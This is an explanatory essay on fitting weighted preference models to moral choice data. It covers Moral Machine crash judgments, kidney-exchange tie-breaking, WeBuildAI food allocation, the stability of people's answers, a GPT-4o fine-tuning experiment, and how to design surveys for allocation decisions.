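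## What datasets of moral choices can teach an AI system

Fine-tuning a language model on crash choices and testing it on choices about who gets a kidney would show how much carries over. It wouldn't explain any failure, because the model has no readable list of how much weight it gives each factor. Many systems that learn values from people's choices use a much simpler model whose weights anyone can read.

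### From choices to weights

This model scores each option by adding up its weighted traits, often written U = w·x, where w stands for the weights and x for the traits. The wider the gap between two scores, the more likely people are to choose the option with the higher one:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make people's recorded choices most probable.

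In an invented example, 100 people answer two crash questions. In the first, 75 spare a young person over an old person, and in the second, 80 spare two old people over one. Only age differs in the first question, so the weight for being young is ln(75/25) = 1.10. Only the number of people differs in the second, so the weight for each person is ln(80/20) = 1.39. A model that adds these weights can predict how people would choose between one young person and two old people, a question they were not asked. The young person scores 1.39 + 1.10 = 2.49 and the two old people score 2.78, so the model predicts that about 43% of people would spare the young person.

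Suppose a hospital uses a model fitted to judgments about car crashes to allocate a ventilator. One patient is 25 with a 20% chance of survival, and the other is 75 with an 80% chance. The model has a weight for age but none for the chance of survival, so it predicts that 75% of people would treat the younger patient.

Keßler and Krumpal's ventilator survey suggests otherwise. By the rough conversion used earlier, 78% of people would choose a 25-year-old over a 75-year-old, and 80% would choose a patient with an 80% chance of survival over one with a 20% chance. These shares give weights of 1.27 for youth and 1.39 for the better chance. If the older patient has the better chance, he or she therefore has a small lead, and only about 47% of people should choose the younger one. The crash model is right about age, but it overestimates the share choosing the younger patient by 28 percentage points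 and picks the wrong patient.

### Missing traits and changed weights

The crash model fails here because prognosis never varied in its training data. A weight of 0, 1.39 or −5 for prognosis would fit the crash answers equally well. Leaving prognosis out of the model sets its weight to 0, which nothing in the data supports.

A model that includes all the right traits can also fail, because people may weigh those traits differently in the new setting. Kneer and Hannikainen's results imply a weight of about 0.04 against moving a fire engine already in use, but about 1.78 against moving oxygen a patient is already using. A model given people's judgments about redirecting oxygen, but using the weight for prior use from the fire engine case, would predict 86% support for withdrawing oxygen from a patient, but actual support was 53%.

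More data of the same kind would fix neither problem. With 100 answers, sampling error alone could move the estimate of 75% by about 8.5 points in either direction. With a million answers from a random sample, that margin shrinks to less than 0.1 points, but the prediction for the ventilator would still be 28 points too high, even though it would look more precise.

A missing trait and a changed weight are easy to confuse. The two vaccine surveys with conflicting results imply weights for the younger person of −0.41 (Duch and colleagues) and 0.69 (Parra-Mujica and colleagues). At least part of the reversal may come from a missing trait, the benefit of a dose, but someone with only the ages and the answers might conclude that people had changed their minds about youth. A missing trait calls for questions that vary it, while a changed weight calls for asking about a familiar trait again in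 the new setting.

### A voting system for self-driving cars

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) presents a system that Awad and two other creators of the Moral Machine helped to propose. The researchers built it from 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people. For each person, they fitted a model that weighs 23 traits, including the number of each type of character and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. They then averaged everyone's weights into one summary model. If a car had no technical way to avoid a crash and legal rules did not settle what it should do, it would choose the outcome with the highest score.

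The system works fast enough for an emergency because the car consults one model instead of 1.3 million. On 3,000 test dilemmas with two outcomes each, the summary model chose the same outcome as a simulated vote of the individual models 98.2% of the time, so averaging loses little information. The researchers could not check whether the individual models match the people they represent, because they did not know how all those people would have voted on a new dilemma.

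The learned models may not match real visitors' preferences, because each visitor made only about 14 choices, too few to determine 23 separate weights. In simulations with ten traits and invented voters, the models picked the right winner out of five options 84.3% of the time after 30 choices per voter, and 92.4% after 100. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of choices and point to later work that assumes people's weights follow a common pattern, which lets the model use everybody's choices to improve its estimate for each person. They also acknowledge that the data contain no probabilities or degrees of harm.

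Virtual democracy uses models of people's preferences as voters, and the result depends on the voting rule. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) used one model per country, fitted to Moral Machine data. Ordinary approval voting and a single combined model chose the same option in 84% of rounds. Their choices matched those of five proportional rules less often. Proportional rules are meant to give minorities a fair share of the decisions over time. Averaging everyone's weights has no such safeguard, so a minority could lose every time.

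Researchers still use the crash data in this way. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (September 2026) treated 137 countries as voters. One of its tests used 10,000 pairs of hypothetical outcomes, with every trait set to a random value between −1 and 1. Many of these outcomes could not occur in a real crash, so the test is more informative about the voting method than about anyone's views on cars.

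### Weights for kidney exchanges and food donations

Some patients who need a kidney have a willing donor who is not a medical match. In a kidney exchange, two or more such pairs swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Several sets can tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues used people's judgments to break the ties.

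The researchers began by asking 100 people which traits should and should not count. Age was the most common suggestion, with 80 people saying it should count and 10 saying it should not, although the instructions had mentioned it as an example. The next most common were health-related behaviour, such as drinking, and general health. They then had people compare the eight resulting types of patient, which Dickerson and colleagues later used to test language models. Young, healthy patients who rarely drank were chosen in 94.0% of their comparisons, and old patients who drank often and had skin cancer in remission were chosen in 6.4%.

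In a simulated exchange, the standard algorithm and the new one each found matches for about 62% of pairs. The standard algorithm treated all eight types of patient alike, but the new one matched the most favoured type nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the difference was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. The people who compared patients could not have foreseen this from the questions.

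Freedman and colleagues did not let the weights override the number of transplants, because their survey had not asked people to choose between, say, two patients of one type and three of another. They also warned that their scores do not measure how important it is to save someone. The most favoured type scored 1.00 and the next 0.24, which means about 81% of people would choose the first, not that saving that patient matters four times as much. For example, if 99 out of 100 people would treat a patient with 11 years to gain rather than one with 10, the model would score the two patients 99 to 1. A planner who mistook those scores for values would save one person with 11 years to gain instead of 98 people with 10.

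The size of the scores hardly mattered for breaking ties. When the researchers kept the order of the eight types but made the gaps between their scores tiny and equal, the simulated exchange matched nearly the same set of patients.

Noothigattu and colleagues also describe WeBuildAI, a project some of them worked on with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. Its system learns which of hundreds of organisations, such as food pantries, should receive each donation. It learns this from people the decision affects: representatives of donors and recipients, volunteers who deliver the food, and the charity's staff.

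| | Voting system for cars | Kidney exchange | WeBuildAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who made the choices | 1.3 million website visitors | 289 online workers | A few dozen people involved in the charity |
| Choices per person | About 14 | 28 | Up to 100 |
| Use of the results | Picks the outcome of an unavoidable crash | Breaks ties between equally large sets of transplants | Helps decide who receives a donation |

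WeBuildAI's models predicted people's choices with roughly 90% accuracy. More choices per person and better-informed participants probably both helped. The researchers in all three projects asked people about the kind of decision the system would make, so none of the projects is evidence that weights carry over from one setting to another.

### People who change their answers

Anyone who models a person's values assumes that the person would give the same answer tomorrow. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* tested this by repeating questions about kidney patients over two weeks. The larger of its two studies analysed answers from 52 people. On pairs of patients where almost everyone agreed, individuals kept to their usual choice more than 99% of the time. On three controversial pairs, they went against their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time, and the paper's summary gives a range of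 10% to 18% across both studies. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six repeated pairs.

People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. For one pair, they spent an average of 13.7 seconds on these answers and 9.1 seconds on the others. Changes were more common when a person's own weights gave the two patients similar scores. Answers to these close calls are therefore the least reliable, but they also teach a model the most because they show the point at which one trait starts to outweigh another.

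The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person, from different sessions, agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs. Models of a simulated person who followed a fixed rule agreed on about 88%, so the method's error explains only part of the disagreement between a real person's sessions. Models of two different people agreed on about 74%. A person's earlier answers therefore predicted their judgments in another session only slightly better than a stranger's answers did.

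In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the exercise with 404 people, who changed 6% to 20% of their answers, depending on the pair. The models also agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some participants seemed to consider fewer traits over time, while others varied without any clear direction. For the least stable people, the models' error rates were 5% to 16% higher. A system should probably learn someone's later view if it changed because they thought about it more, but not if it changed because they were tired. It isn't possible to tell which happened from the choices alone.

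Inconsistent answers can also look like a change in values. Suppose 75% of people's considered judgments favour the young both on the road and in hospital, but people mistakenly give the opposite answer 5% of the time on the road and 20% of the time in hospital, where the questions are harder. The observed share of answers favouring the young would be 72.5% on the road and 65% in hospital, and the weight for youth would fall from 0.97 to 0.62 even though nobody's values had changed. Every other weight would shrink by a similar proportion, so comparing the ratio of two weights across settings is safer than comparing the size of one.

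### Strategies that a sum of weights misses

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans while they chose between kidney patients. Half used thresholds or otherwise treated a trait in a way that a simple weight does not capture. One participant cared whether a patient had any dependents but not whether there were one or two, because losing a parent is terrible either way. Others thought time on the waiting list mattered only after about five years. Some counted dependents only if the children, or the patient, were young. Many ignored small differences, and some used a single trait to decide hard choices.

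A model that gives every dependent the same weight can mispredict people's choices. Suppose that 80% of people choose a patient with two dependents over one with none, and that nobody distinguishes between one dependent and two. A logistic model with a single weight per dependent would set it at ln(80/20) ÷ 2 = 0.69. It would then predict that 67% of people favour a patient with two dependents over a patient with one, when the true figure is 50%.

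Researchers could fix this by adding a trait for having any dependents at all. But participants used different thresholds, and a model with every possible threshold and combination would need far more answers from each person. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated a way to ask fewer questions, in which an algorithm chooses the most informative one to ask next. When the simulated people followed a series of rules and the algorithm fitted a weighted sum, choosing questions this way could at best bring the model near the closest weighted sum, which still made many wrong predictions.

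The interviews are only partial evidence against simple models. The twenty participants explained three choices each, and they may not have described accurately how they decide. Some did add up points for each patient. When the interviewers described five strategies, many participants said that weighting the traits came closest to their own, although they could not give exact weights. A weighted sum may predict most choices in the setting where researchers fitted it, even if nobody reasons that way. Using it in a new setting is riskier, because combinations of traits that were rare in the training data may be common there.

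Four participants also changed their minds about a trait while explaining it, but a survey would have recorded only their final choices. One first said that a patient's working hours should not matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life.

### Agents trained on a game and tested on crashes

Instead of learning values from people's choices, a system can learn them from examples that follow a chosen theory. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, did this with GPT-4o and then tested whether the training affected its answers about crashes. The training examples came from a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. One copy of GPT-4o learned from 400 examples in which a player maximises its own payoff. Another learned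 from 400 examples based on Kant's idea that people should act as they would want everyone to act:

value of a strategy = ½ × own expected payoff + ½ × own payoff if the other player used the same strategy

The researchers then gave both copies, and the original GPT-4o, questions from a 2016 survey about self-driving cars. All three models always answered that a car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, while 74% to 79% of people gave that answer. Because the original model already answered this way, this result is not evidence that the training carried over.

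The models did differ on questions about which car to buy. In these questions, the buyer rides with a family member or a coworker, and 20 pedestrians are in danger. The table gives the average willingness to buy each car, on a scale from 0 to 100. The human figures for the first two rows are estimates read from a graph.

| | Original GPT-4o | Self-interested copy | Kantian copy | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
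| Car that saves the most lives, with family | 66 | 20 | 66 | 27 |
| Car that saves the most lives, with coworker | 71 | 88 | 67 | 37 |
| Car that protects its passengers, with family | 14 | 0 | 7 | 46 |
| Car that protects its passengers, with coworker | 21 | 1 | 2 | 41 |

Lu and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of stable preferences that persist outside the game. The training clearly changed the self-interested copy, which became much less willing to buy the life-saving car when a family member was aboard. But this copy also showed almost no interest in the car that protects its passengers, which a self-interested buyer should want because the buyer is one of them. The Kantian copy was about as willing to buy the life-saving car as the original model, so the training had little visible effect there. Training on a few hundred examples from one setting can therefore change a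 model's answers in a very different setting without reliably transferring the principle behind the examples. The experiment did not test whether training on crashes carries over to allocation, but it gives little reason to assume that this would work better.

### Designing a dataset for allocation decisions

A dataset for rationing ventilators should consist mainly of questions about rationing ventilators. A random sample of 1,000 people answering one question each is enough to give a result within about three percentage points, compared with the 28-point error in the earlier example. But every new setting needs its own survey, and the questions need realistic medical facts. Asking the people most affected, as WeBuildAI did, may produce more careful answers, but the group will be small and its members will have interests of their own.

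Respondents should be able to choose equal treatment or a lottery, because a forced choice hides how many people want that. However, researchers can't learn from these answers how people trade one trait against another. If 60% choose the lottery, researchers need two and a half times as many respondents to get as many informative choices as a forced choice would give. They can recover some of the lost information by asking people who chose the lottery whom they would pick without one, as long as they record the two answers separately.

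No wording is neutral, so researchers should describe the same choices in several ways, such as by lives saved and by lives lost. This divides the sample into smaller groups and may produce different weights, with nothing in the data to show which is correct. Reporting the whole range is still more honest than presenting the result of one wording as the public's view. If different weights within that range lead to different decisions, the survey results are not enough to choose between them.

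Asking some questions more than once shows how much of the disagreement between a model and a person comes from the person's own inconsistency. If people reverse 14% of their answers to hard questions, even a model that always predicts their usual choice will be wrong 14% of the time on those questions. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, repeated questions made up 12 of the 60 in each session. Returning for later sessions was a bigger burden on participants. Only 404 of the 1,410 participants gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and they may have been unusually patient or consistent.

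When two patients' scores are close, a system could also hold a lottery or refer the case to a person. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* points out that the patients care which of them is chosen, even if the person choosing is indifferent. Someone would have to decide how close the scores must be for a lottery or referral.

Respondents should judge rules as well as choose between individual patients. When asked how they made their own choices, some interviewees described the policy they would recommend, which suggests that the two can differ. A survey could show respondents the likely results of each rule, such as the number of deaths and the effect on patients with rare blood types. Rules are harder to understand than pairs of patients, and people may support a rule but reject its result in a particular case. The designers would then have to decide which judgment takes priority, or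 ask respondents to reconsider both.

Finally, researchers should set aside some allocation choices and use them only to test the finished model. This leaves fewer for training, and the test may show that the model is not good enough to use. Overall accuracy can hide poor performance on hard cases. If 80% of the test questions are easy and the model gets 95% of them right, it will score about 86% overall even if it only guesses between two options on the rest. The test should therefore report hard cases separately, especially those in which age and prognosis favour different patients.

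### A place for crash data

Crash data still have practical advantages. They already exist and cover far more countries than any of the allocation surveys. Researchers can use them to decide which countries to study first and to identify traits that are likely to divide people. Crash scenarios also vary the number of lives at stake, which a question about two patients and one ventilator does not. In the toy example, a young person's score of 2.49 equals that of about 1.8 old people. A planner with many doses needs an exchange rate like this, which a simple preference for one patient over another cannot provide. The planner should check the rate in the new setting, though, because Parra-Mujica and colleagues' figure is about two and a half older people for one younger person.

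Crash weights can also serve as a first guess that allocation data then correct. A standard way to combine the two is to give each estimate more influence the smaller its expected error:

combined weight = (crash weight ÷ s² + hospital weight ÷ e²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ e²)

Here s is how much weights typically differ between settings, and e is the sampling error in the hospital survey. Suppose the crash weight for youth is 1.10, the hospital weight is 0.60, and s is 0.5. With 50 hospital answers, e is about 0.3 and the combined weight is 0.73. With 1,000 answers, e is about 0.07 and the combined weight is 0.61, so the crash data have little effect on it.

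This method needs a reasonable value for s, which researchers can estimate only by measuring several of the same traits in both settings. If they set s too low, millions of crash answers will outweigh the hospital survey. The method also cannot supply a weight for prognosis or for time already spent on a ventilator, because the crash data provide no initial estimate of either.
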